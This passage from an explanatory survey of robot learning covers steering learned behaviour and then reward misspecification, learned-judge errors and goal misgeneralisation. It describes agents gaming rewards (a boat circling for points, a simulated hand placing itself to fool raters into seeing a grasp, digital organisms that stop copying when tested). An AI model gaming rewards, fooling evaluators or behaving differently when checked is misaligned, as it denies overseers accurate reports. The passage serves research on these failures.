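| SRSD | The name of the behaviour in a clip, or "irrelevant" | During training | 1,400 simulated labels, or 400 real ones in a simpler test |
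| COLLIE | A rating of good, neutral or bad | During training | 40 or 100, mostly simulated |

These amounts don't show which methods are more efficient, because the tasks differ so much. COLLIE used its 40 labels mostly to teach a robot where it could go, while SRSD used its 1,400 to teach robots several kinds of movement. Nobody has yet compared FoG, SRSD and COLLIE on the same tasks.

A more important difference is how much people need to foresee. Traits and descriptions take little effort, but people have to think of them before seeing what the robot does. A person who asks a fruit-sorting arm not to drop fruit may not think to forbid squeezing it. With comparisons and labels, people can respond to squeezing when they see it, but they have to keep watching the robot.

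Labelling also works only if the agent produces behaviour worth labelling. When Hussonnois and colleagues chose clips of a one-legged robot at random, only 2% showed a behaviour on their list. SRSD raised that share to more than half by using its early predictions to select promising clips. But if the robot never hops during its early exploration, people have no hops to label.

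## Can a learned behaviour be called up on request?

Once a robot has learned to hop, people still need a way to tell it when to hop. SRSD let them pick a category from a list fixed before training, but many requests won't match any category on the list. A person might instead describe the outcome they want, write a rule that scores the robot's behaviour, or give an instruction in words or pictures.

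### Asking for an outcome

Training a goal-conditioned policy is slow if the agent earns a reward only when it reaches the goal, because early attempts nearly always fail. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay in 2017 to address this problem. As *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) explains, the method takes a failed attempt, replaces the intended goal with a situation the agent reached later in the same attempt, and recalculates the rewards.

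Suppose the fruit-sorting arm has to push a banana along a row of five squares, from square 1 to square 5. It has time for three pushes, and the second one misses:

| Push | Banana before | Banana after | Reward if the goal is square 5 | Reward if the goal is square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square 1 | Square 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Square 2 | Square 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Square 2 | Square 3 | 0 | 1 |

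The attempt earns no reward under the original goal, so the arm has little to learn from. The same three pushes count as a success under the new goal, and training on them teaches the policy how to get a banana to square 3. Because one network handles every goal, this training also makes later attempts at squares 4 and 5 more likely to work. The joystick robot also reused its failures, but it looked them up in a memory, while hindsight replay trains a network on them.

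In the original experiments, a robot arm learned to push, slide and pick up objects with only a success-or-failure reward. But the method can only relabel an attempt with something that happened in it. If the banana never leaves the table, the arm gets no examples of putting it in a basket. These goals also describe only where things should end up, so they can't express a request such as "keep moving, but stay low".

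### Asking with a reward function

A reward function can express that request, but an ordinary agent would have to train again for each new one. Forward-backward representations move the training to before anyone has chosen a reward. The agent gathers experience and learns two networks from it:

- The backward network $B(s)$ gives each situation $s$ a list of numbers, called its features.
- The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where the agent will spend its time if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows skill $z$.

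Training adjusts the networks until their product predicts how often the agent will visit each situation. When a user supplies a reward function $r$, the system averages the features of the situations in its stored experience, weighted by their reward:

$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[r(s)\,B(s)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of situations in that experience. With both networks unchanged, the agent then picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, which estimates total future reward.

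Take a world with three situations: the banana is on the table, in the basket or on the floor. Each makes up a third of the stored experience, and their features are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. A user gives a reward of 1 for the basket, −1 for the floor and 0 for the table. The skill vector is

$$z = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[0\,(1,0,0) + 1\,(0,1,0) - 1\,(0,0,1)\right] = \left(0, \tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

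The banana is now on the table. The arm can sweep it left into the basket, sweep it right onto the floor, or leave it alone, and the banana then stays where it is for ten time steps. The forward network's output is the number of steps in each situation, multiplied by three because each situation is a third of the experience:

| Action | $F$ | $F^\top z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep left | (0, 30, 0) | 10 |
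| Sweep right | (0, 0, 30) | −10 |
| Leave it | (30, 0, 0) | 0 |

The arm sweeps left and collects a reward of exactly 10. If the next user gives a reward of 1 for the table and 0 for everything else, $z$ becomes $(\tfrac{1}{3},0,0)$ and the best action is to leave the banana alone.

A real robot encounters too many situations for each to have its own feature, so the networks have to compress them. A reward can then only call up behaviour that depends on differences the features preserve. If the networks gave the basket and the floor the same features, the rewards of 1 and −1 would cancel out, $z$ would be zero, and the user's request would have no effect.

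Two systems from 2025 applied this approach to humanoids. Meta Motivo controls a simulated human body, and its training also used recordings of human movement to keep its behaviour humanlike. BFM-Zero controls a physical humanoid robot. Users of either system can supply a reward, a target pose or a movement to follow, which the system converts into a value of $z$. A policy trained for one reward usually still earns more of it than Meta Motivo does, but that policy has to be trained first.

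### Asking in words and pictures

Most people would rather say what they want than write a formula. A vision-language-action model is a foundation model trained further to turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. Such models learn largely from demonstrations in which a person controls the robot remotely. They are therefore evidence of how well people can command and recombine behaviour, but much weaker evidence of whether a robot can discover it.

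A short instruction leaves a lot out. "Open the fridge door" doesn't say how to grip the handle or how fast to pull. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model from the company Physical Intelligence that accepts a much fuller request:

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables |
| Current step | Pick up the peeler |
| Subgoal images | Pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds from now |
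| Speed | 8,000 time steps for the whole task |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 |
| Mistakes | None |

The last three labels describe how an episode went. They let the researchers train on clumsy demonstrations, failures and recordings of earlier models, some of which had practised by reinforcement learning. A model trained on such a mixture without labels tends to average good and bad behaviour, but a labelled mixture can teach it what poor work looks like, so the user can ask for good work. In tests, the researchers always requested top quality, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recorded episodes had matched.

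To test whether the labels mattered, the researchers trained eight models to fold laundry. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations, or all of them, each with and without labels. Models trained without labels could get worse as lower-quality demonstrations were added, while those trained with labels kept improving.

The subgoal images come from a separate world model, which generates a new set every four seconds or whenever the current step changes. It was trained on web images and videos, so it can sometimes generate an image of the result of an instruction that the robot has never carried out. During training, the researchers randomly left out parts of the request so that users could leave parts out too.

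### Unusual instructions

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with the company's earlier models on easy and difficult requests. All of them could follow "put the spoon to the left of the fork", but the earlier models did much worse on requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". π0.7 handled these better, and its performance improved further when it was given subgoal images.

In a harder test, the researchers asked the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed. Robots clearing a table in that data had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the researchers asked for rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when it had only seen food moved the other way. The earlier models struggled with both tasks. π0.7 did much better, but on the microwave task it needed subgoal images as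 well as the verbal instruction, even though the objects and doors were familiar.

Whether π0.7 could do a new task depended heavily on the task's length. It could perform some short ones straight away, such as wiping headphones with a cloth, but it could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. It could do so when a person gave it step-by-step instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second model on these coaching sessions to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well with that model as with the human coach.

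π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60–80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. A task or pairing counted as unseen if nobody had deliberately collected data for it. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is too large for them to rule out that it contains related behaviour, perhaps under another label.

One result comes closer to discovery. π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, for which it had no laundry data, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The people who had demonstrated folding on a smaller robot often tilted the gripper towards the cloth, but π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suited the larger arms better. Nobody had demonstrated folding a shirt that way. It may still have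 been a recombination of learned behaviours, since the training data included the large arms picking up many other objects.

### Commands at several levels of detail

A user may need to say "a bit further left" as well as "clear the table". In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to accept six styles of command:

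- a whole task, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- one step of it, such as "reach for the carrot"
- a basic movement, such as "move left"
- a path for the gripper, given as points in the camera image
- a location, such as "grasp at" followed by image coordinates
- a combination of these

Coordinates are useful when a robot doesn't know the name of an object. A robot that has never encountered the word "lychee" may still be able to pick one up, because it has handled other things of that shape, and a user can request this by giving the lychee's coordinates.

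The researchers used foundation models to find the objects, movements and gripper paths in existing recordings and to describe each step in every style, so they needed no new demonstrations. This turned 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands. During training, a randomly chosen command replaced the original label.

No single style of command worked best everywhere, so Chen, Bhatia and colleagues had a vision-language model watch the scene and choose the commands. They tried one model trained for this task and one off-the-shelf model that could look back at which commands had worked. On a physical robot arm, both outperformed earlier systems of the same general kind, whose planners could usually give only one type of command.

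A good planner can't make up for a controller that doesn't follow instructions. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) studied systems that pair a planner with a controller, swapping one part at a time. The planner's size made little difference as long as it reasoned before answering, but the choice of controller mattered a great deal. The worst of the three controllers was a small one with extra training on demonstrations from the simulator used for testing, and it did particularly badly on long tasks. Hu and colleagues think the extra training weakened its ability to follow instructions, so that a slight rewording could cause mistakes.

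### Measuring steerability

Success rates on separate tasks can hide this weakness. If a robot always starts a task from the beginning, it may never have to choose between the instruction and what it was already doing. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, change the instruction partway through. Their simulated test has ten tasks in a single scene. The robot begins one task, and at various moments the researchers switch to each of the other nine, with ten attempts per switch. The score is the proportion of attempts that complete the new task:

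| Model | Steerability score |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.252 |
| MolmoAct | 0.295 |
| π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7 | 0.403 |

All three models succeed more than 90% of the time when they do the tasks separately. Switching tasks partway through is harder, because the robot may first have to put down what it is holding. But the gap in success rates between the two conditions is large enough to matter if people need to interrupt the robot.

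Chen, Tian and colleagues also define a measure for any pair of tasks $i$ and $j$:

$$\text{SCR}_{i\leftrightarrow j} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}^{\text{steer}}_{i\leftrightarrow j}|}{|\mathcal{S}^{\text{union}}_{i,j}|}$$

The denominator is the number of situations from which the robot can reliably complete at least one of the tasks, and the numerator is the number from which it can reliably switch between them in either direction. With 100 situations of the first kind and 30 of the second, the ratio is 0.3. Like the steerability gap in image models, the ratio distinguishes what a system can do from what people can get it to do.

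The researchers blame the training data. In a typical dataset, each demonstration has one instruction from start to finish. Once the arm is moving towards the oven, the camera image is enough to predict its next movement, so a network can ignore the instruction and still match the demonstration.

They look for the moments when this happens by measuring how much the instruction $L$ affects the action $A$ in a given situation $s$:

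$$I_s(A;L) = H_s(A) - H_s(A \mid L)$$

Here $H_s$ is the entropy in situation $s$. DIAYN used a similar quantity as a reward for learning distinct skills, while ReSteer uses it as a diagnostic. For two equally likely instructions, the value is zero if the robot acts the same way under both, so switching instructions in that situation can't change what it does. The value is 1 bit if the two sets of actions never overlap. A high value shows only that the robot responds to the instruction, not that it does the right thing. Still, the measure had a correlation of 0.74 with the steerability score across different models and training methods, and it requires no test runs.

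ReSteer then generates short movements that lead from the middle of one task into another, concentrating on moments when the instruction has little effect. In simulation, it also trains the policy on its own successful switches, which raised steerability by about 10 percentage points.

On a physical arm in a mock kitchen, π0.5 switched tasks successfully 7% of the time without further training. Fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations of the four kitchen tasks raised its success to 90% on tasks done separately, but only to 33% on switching between them. Adding ReSteer's movements raised switching success to 73%. The exact gain is uncertain because the results for the five individual switches average 24%, 40% and 84%, rather than 7%, 33% and 73%. By either set of figures, ReSteer roughly doubles the switching success of ordinary fine-tuning.

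Fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations can make a model worse at switching tasks partway through. When the original π0.5 was on its way to close the oven and was told to put a bowl on the shelf instead, it succeeded every time. After fine-tuning, its success rate on this switch fell to zero, and ReSteer brought it back up to 80%.

### When no wording works

When an instruction fails, people usually try rephrasing it. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, point out that the result is hard to predict, because two instructions with nearly the same meaning can produce very different behaviour. No wording will help if the model is ignoring its instructions or if the movement is outside what it has learned, as when someone asks a robot that only picks up and places things to pour from a cup.

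Jeong and colleagues trained a second model to find better wordings, while leaving the robot's own model unchanged. It works in three stages:

1. A vision-language model describes, frame by frame, what the robot is doing in videos of its behaviour. The second model learns to give instructions in this style.
2. For each task, a language model writes 16 variations on a whole sequence of instructions. The robot tries them, and the second model trains on the one that most improves success over the original request.
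3. A predictor learns to judge from the first image whether changing the instructions will help. If it isn't confident enough, the robot gets the original request.

The last stage matters because, after the first stage alone, the learned wordings improved results in the training environments but worsened them in unfamiliar ones. To set the confidence threshold, Jeong and colleagues collect cases in which the new wording reduced success. If they are willing to intervene in 10% of such cases, they set the threshold so that confidence exceeds it in only 10% of them. The guarantee holds for new situations drawn from the same distribution as those cases, but the situations a robot meets in an unfamiliar kitchen may not be.

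In familiar environments, the full system improved performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a physical arm. The robot's own model never changed, so the improvement had to come from abilities it already had but that the original instructions had failed to elicit.

### Steering below the level of words

People can also influence how a model turns a request into movement, for example by exaggerating the effect of a label. π0.7 can calculate its next action with and without the label "quality 5", then shift the action further in the direction of the difference. Ai and colleagues used this method on dexterous tasks. Other researchers adjust a model's internal features to blend behaviours, but Chen, Tian and colleagues note that these methods often work only within predefined skills or keep one setting for a whole episode.

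Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, use the random numbers from which many robot models build their actions. A flow-matching model starts with random noise $a_0$ and turns it into an action $a_1$ through a series of small steps:

$$a_{t+h} = a_t + h\,v_\theta(a_t, t \mid o)$$

where $v_\theta$ is the trained network, $o$ is what the robot observes and $h$ is the step size. The same noise always gives the same action in the same situation, so whoever chooses the noise also chooses the action. The difficulty is that nobody can tell by looking at the noise what it will produce. An earlier method used reinforcement learning to find good noise by trial and error.

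Tang and colleagues run the steps backwards instead. A person or a vision-language model gives a rough direction for the gripper, such as left. A program turns this into a crude straight-line motion, which would seldom complete a task by itself. The system traces that motion back to the noise that would have produced it, then runs the model forwards from that noise. Infinitely small steps would return the same crude motion, but with only ten steps the result drifts towards movements the model has learned, so "left" can become a reach for the bowl on the left. For precise movements such as grasping, the person can hand control back to the model.

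A small network can learn from these guided runs to choose the noise by itself. Trained on ten examples in less than a minute, it raised success by up to 95 percentage points on some tasks. Tang and colleagues also started the trial-and-error method from a single guided success. The method then improved on tasks the original model nearly always failed, including several on which standard reinforcement learning had made no progress.

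## What happens when the reward does not capture what people want?

A robot can switch tasks on request and still do the wrong thing if its training reward measured something slightly different from what people wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

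In that case, the learning algorithm worked, but the reward was flawed. The hide-and-seek agents that rode boxes similarly exploited the rules of their game. Goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, can happen even when the reward is correct.

### Why more search finds more loopholes

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the behaviours a robot arm might try would earn a high reward for the wrong reason. If the arm tries $n$ behaviours independently, the chance that it hits at least one of these is

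$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a loophole on each independent try, its chance of finding it at least once is 1% after 100 tries, 63% after 10,000 and more than 99.9% after 100,000. Real training repeats and refines whatever scores well, so a single accidental discovery may be enough for the agent to learn the loophole. The loophole is also often easier than the task, as flipping a block is easier than stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so the reward has to become more accurate as algorithms improve.

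A designer might accept an imperfect reward if increasing it never made the true outcome worse. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* shows that when policies may choose their actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions that rank policies differently can have this property only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless for training. Useful pairs exist when the set of possible policies is more limited. The result implies that an imperfect reward nearly always has a loophole, but it does not show that training will find it.

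### Three faulty rewards and their repairs

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that he selected creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement.

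A later researcher, Peter Krcah, had to fix his reward more than once. He wanted creatures that jumped, so he selected for the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that scored well without moving. He then measured how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high, which looked like a breakthrough until Krcah watched them. Each had a heavy "head" on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot swung up into the air.

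Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how varied these failures are but cannot reliably show how often they occur.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress towards the finish, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average.

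Krakovna and colleagues attribute the loop to reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards along the way to make a goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it has a particular mathematical form. With a reward of that form, the boat could have gained a point for each metre of progress and lost one for each metre back, so a full circle would have earned nothing. OpenAI proposed other fixes, including human demonstrations, human feedback and learning from many similar games, but its post doesn't report testing any of them.

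The third case is the simulated robot hand that learned from people's comparisons of video clips and only appeared to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* explains that the hand fooled the raters by placing itself between the camera and the object. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Rewording the task would not have helped, because the raters knew what they wanted but couldn't see whether they had got it.

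### More capable agents and longer training

Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the problem more systematically. They built nine faulty rewards in four environments, trained agents on them and evaluated the results with the true reward. The faults were of three kinds, which a fruit-sorting arm can illustrate:

- The reward includes the right considerations but weighs them wrongly, for example by valuing speed too much compared with bruising.
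- It uses a poor substitute for what matters, such as the speed of the gripper instead of the pressure on the fruit.
- It covers too little, such as bruises only on the side of the fruit that faces the camera.

More capable agents exploited faults in the reward more effectively. In some cases, as the model's capacity grew, its behaviour changed abruptly and the true reward dropped. Testing a small agent may therefore not reveal problems that appear in a larger one.

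Robot researchers now often replace hand-written rewards with learned models that watch a video and score the attempt. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested what happens when a policy trains on such scores. They told a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers, with the upper one already partly open. At first, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. They then trained it with two learned reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, and separately with the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. The changes, in percentage points, were:

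| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

When Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a physical arm, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. The increase from 8.3% to 10.0% is too small to distinguish from no change.

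Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The success rate alone would have suggested that Robometer worked, and its overall accuracy also looked good. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards a high score $r$ but penalises departures from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then produces an attempt $\tau$ with probability

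$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. On average, Robometer gave successes 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. As a simplification, give every attempt the average score for its type and set $\beta$ to 0.5. Successes then rise from 17% to about 30% of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 23%. Both replace the low-scoring failures, even though successes still score highest.

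Stronger optimisation can then make the agent perform worse on the intended task. In a more restricted set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise for the policy, one algorithm concentrated on the highest-scoring ones. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and successes fell. These experiments varied the strength of training rather than the agent's capability, so they complement the 2022 results but do not repeat them.

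### When a judge accepts failures

False acceptance does the most damage when an agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an arm truly succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and a judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts:

| | Attempts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 200 | 180 |
| Failures | 9,800 | 490 |

The judge accepts 670 attempts, and 490 of them, or 73%, are failures. In general, if the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of successes and $f$ of failures, the share of failures among accepted attempts is

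$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pt}$$

With the same judge and an agent that succeeds half the time, only about 5% of accepted attempts are failures. If the agent succeeds 2% of the time, the judge would have to be 49 times as likely to accept a success as a failure for half of the accepted attempts to be genuine. Open-ended learning keeps giving agents tasks they can barely do, and on those tasks even a judge with a fairly low error rate supplies mostly bad examples.

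Measured error rates are often much higher than 5%. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. If it misjudged successes and failures at the same rate, about 94% of the attempts it accepted from the arm in the example would be failures.

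One of the sources consists entirely of failures, 30 episodes in all, so every acceptance there is an error. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 60% of them, or 43% in a second run with more deterministic settings. Gemma-4-31B-it, the second-best judge overall, accepted 27%, and RoboReward-8B accepted all of them. Thirty episodes are too few for precise rates, but all the figures are far above 5%.

Judges did best when the outcome depended on which object had moved and worst when it depended on contact. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole. Navasardyan and colleagues also informally inspected some of the written reasoning of one model, Gemma, and found that it tended to resolve doubt in favour of success. In one case, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's output described the apple as clearly visible inside. More reasoning would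 probably not fix this, since Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

Training models specifically to judge robots has not solved the problem either. In *FailBench*, all five purpose-built judges scored below the general models they had been built from, though two of the differences were tiny. *RoboReward* (2026) introduced RoboReward-8B, which had the lowest error on that paper's own benchmark but scored only 0.62 in *FailBench*. The judge in Chen's *RoboJev* (2026) reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new episodes from a familiar robot model, but on robots and laboratories it had not seen, it separated successes from failures no better than the model it was built from.

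All these tests use robot videos, so they don't show how often Gemini misjudged SIMA 2 in ASKA, but they add to the doubts about its scores there.

### Checking against the truth

The drawer experiment shows the value of ground truth, since training on the simulator's record raised successes without a clear rise in wrong-drawer failures. But a real kitchen has no such record, and having people label every attempt would remove the reason for using a learned judge.

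Luo and colleagues therefore suggest a check before training. People run the initial policy, label each attempt and compare the judge's scores. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. Its predictions were right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them before training. However, people can only label a type of failure they have already thought of.

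They also corrected the reward without labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have done nothing. Successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's record. The method needs a simulator during training, although the resulting policies also made fewer of these errors on the physical arm. It also hides unintended damage. A robot that opened the right drawer but knocked over a cup would still get full credit, because the cup would be upright again in the new images.

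Even a check on real behaviour can fail if the search can adapt to it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. When Ofria made the inputs resemble normal conditions, the organisms sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their copying, so some still passed. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast they copied themselves in their normal environment.

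### Adding judges, penalties and human feedback

Using several judges would help a great deal if their mistakes were independent. With three judges like the one in the example, a majority would accept only 0.7% of failures, and the share of failures among accepted attempts would fall from 73% to about 27%. In practice, when Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of the three strongest judges, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, at about three times the cost. Cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome gave a similar gain with a single judge, correcting 223 wrong judgments but making 160 correct ones wrong.

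*VLAW* (2026) reports that a judge asked for a plain yes or no was too optimistic. The researchers instead accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false acceptances. A stricter threshold can also reject genuine successes, which matters more when an agent succeeds only 2% of the time.

Luo and colleagues tried to solve the wrong-drawer problem with a simple penalty for side effects, giving no reward if any unnamed object moved. This failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers slightly and lost their reward. A penalty that grew with the size of the disturbance might work better, but it would have to distinguish harmless nudges from harmful ones, which again requires people to specify what they care about.

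People can also keep correcting the reward as the agent changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared feedback given throughout training with feedback given only at the start. With only early feedback, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, resulting in extremely long, repetitive rallies. The reward model had learned from the agent's early, unskilled play and gave poor guidance once the agent improved. In this comparison, a program generated the preferences from the true score, so the result shows that continued feedback helps when it is accurate.

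Real raters are slower and less reliable. Christiano and colleagues reduced the work by asking for comparisons less often as training went on, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. The team also tried to pick the most informative clips by showing people those on which several reward models disagreed, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. If the raters are fooled, as they were by the robot hand, all the models will share an error, and disagreement between them can't reveal it.

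## Does the agent keep to the intended goal in new situations?

A robot arm trained to sort fruit can put a lemon in with the bananas even if its reward was accurate. If bananas were the only yellow things on its training table, sorting by colour earned the same reward as sorting by type of fruit. Which rule the arm learned may then have depended on whether its network learns colour more easily than shape.

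### Wrong goal, poor skill or faulty reward

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that keep their abilities in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. The arm could also mishandle the lemon for other reasons:

| Failure | What the arm does with the lemon | Score under the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Fumbles it or gets stuck | Low |
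| Faulty reward | Puts it in the basket, because the reward wrongly counts any yellow fruit | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Puts it neatly in the basket, although the reward takes off points for this | Low |

Designers can tell from the arm's score what to fix. If the arm scores well while doing something nobody wanted, they need to fix the reward. If it skilfully does something that scores badly, the reward is fine, and they need to change what the arm experiences in training.

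*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between incompetence and skilled pursuit of the wrong goal with an agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and it gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers turned its camera image upside down, the agent became incompetent and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still avoided obstacles skilfully but followed the partner to one wrong sphere after another.

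The agent did much worse with this partner than a policy that moved at random. It received its recent rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. Nobody had rewarded it for following anyone, but following had always led to the right spheres.

Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not its network contains anything like a desire. They count a failure in a new situation as incompetence unless the agent is capable of the intended task there, meaning that a little further training would get it to do the task.

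Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test. It compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other is that it follows a fixed rule, such as "turn left at a wall". A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability averaged over many possible rules. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a policy walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed. For a policy that wandered at random once it had lost its memorised route, the figure was about 7%. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds, so in their other experiments they judged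 the agents' goals by watching what they did.

### The coin that moved

The best-known of these experiments uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach.

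The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which in training also took them to the coin and was probably easier to learn.

The training levels were varied enough to teach the agents to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of them, the agents missed it far less often in the test. Higher percentages helped more. Including some levels with the coin away from the right-hand end therefore mattered more than the total number of levels.

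Success rates are hard to interpret in this game because an agent running to the right often bumps into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues similarly compared their agents with a policy that could not see the coin. Their agents missed the coin less often than that policy did, even when they had trained only with the coin at the end.

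Agents that seemed to have learned to "go right" might instead have been heading for the wall beside the coin. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

The agent's network also contained a value predictor, which estimates future reward and guides the policy during training. Its estimates were highest just to the left of the wall and did not change noticeably when a coin was present. The predictor had therefore learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to go right, and neither had learned about the coin. Inspecting the predictor to find out what the agent would do would have given the wrong answer.

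Other experiments in the same study show what else an agent can mistake for its goal:

- **A colour.** An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- **A useful step.** An agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.
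- **A place that is only roughly right.** An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still headed for that corner when the training mazes put the cheese anywhere in a small region around it. The region had to be quite large before the agent reliably looked for the cheese itself.

### When the agent changes its own world

In CoinRun, the researchers created the new situation by moving the coin. An agent can also create a new situation by succeeding. This is a particular concern in open-ended learning because the agent continues after it succeeds.

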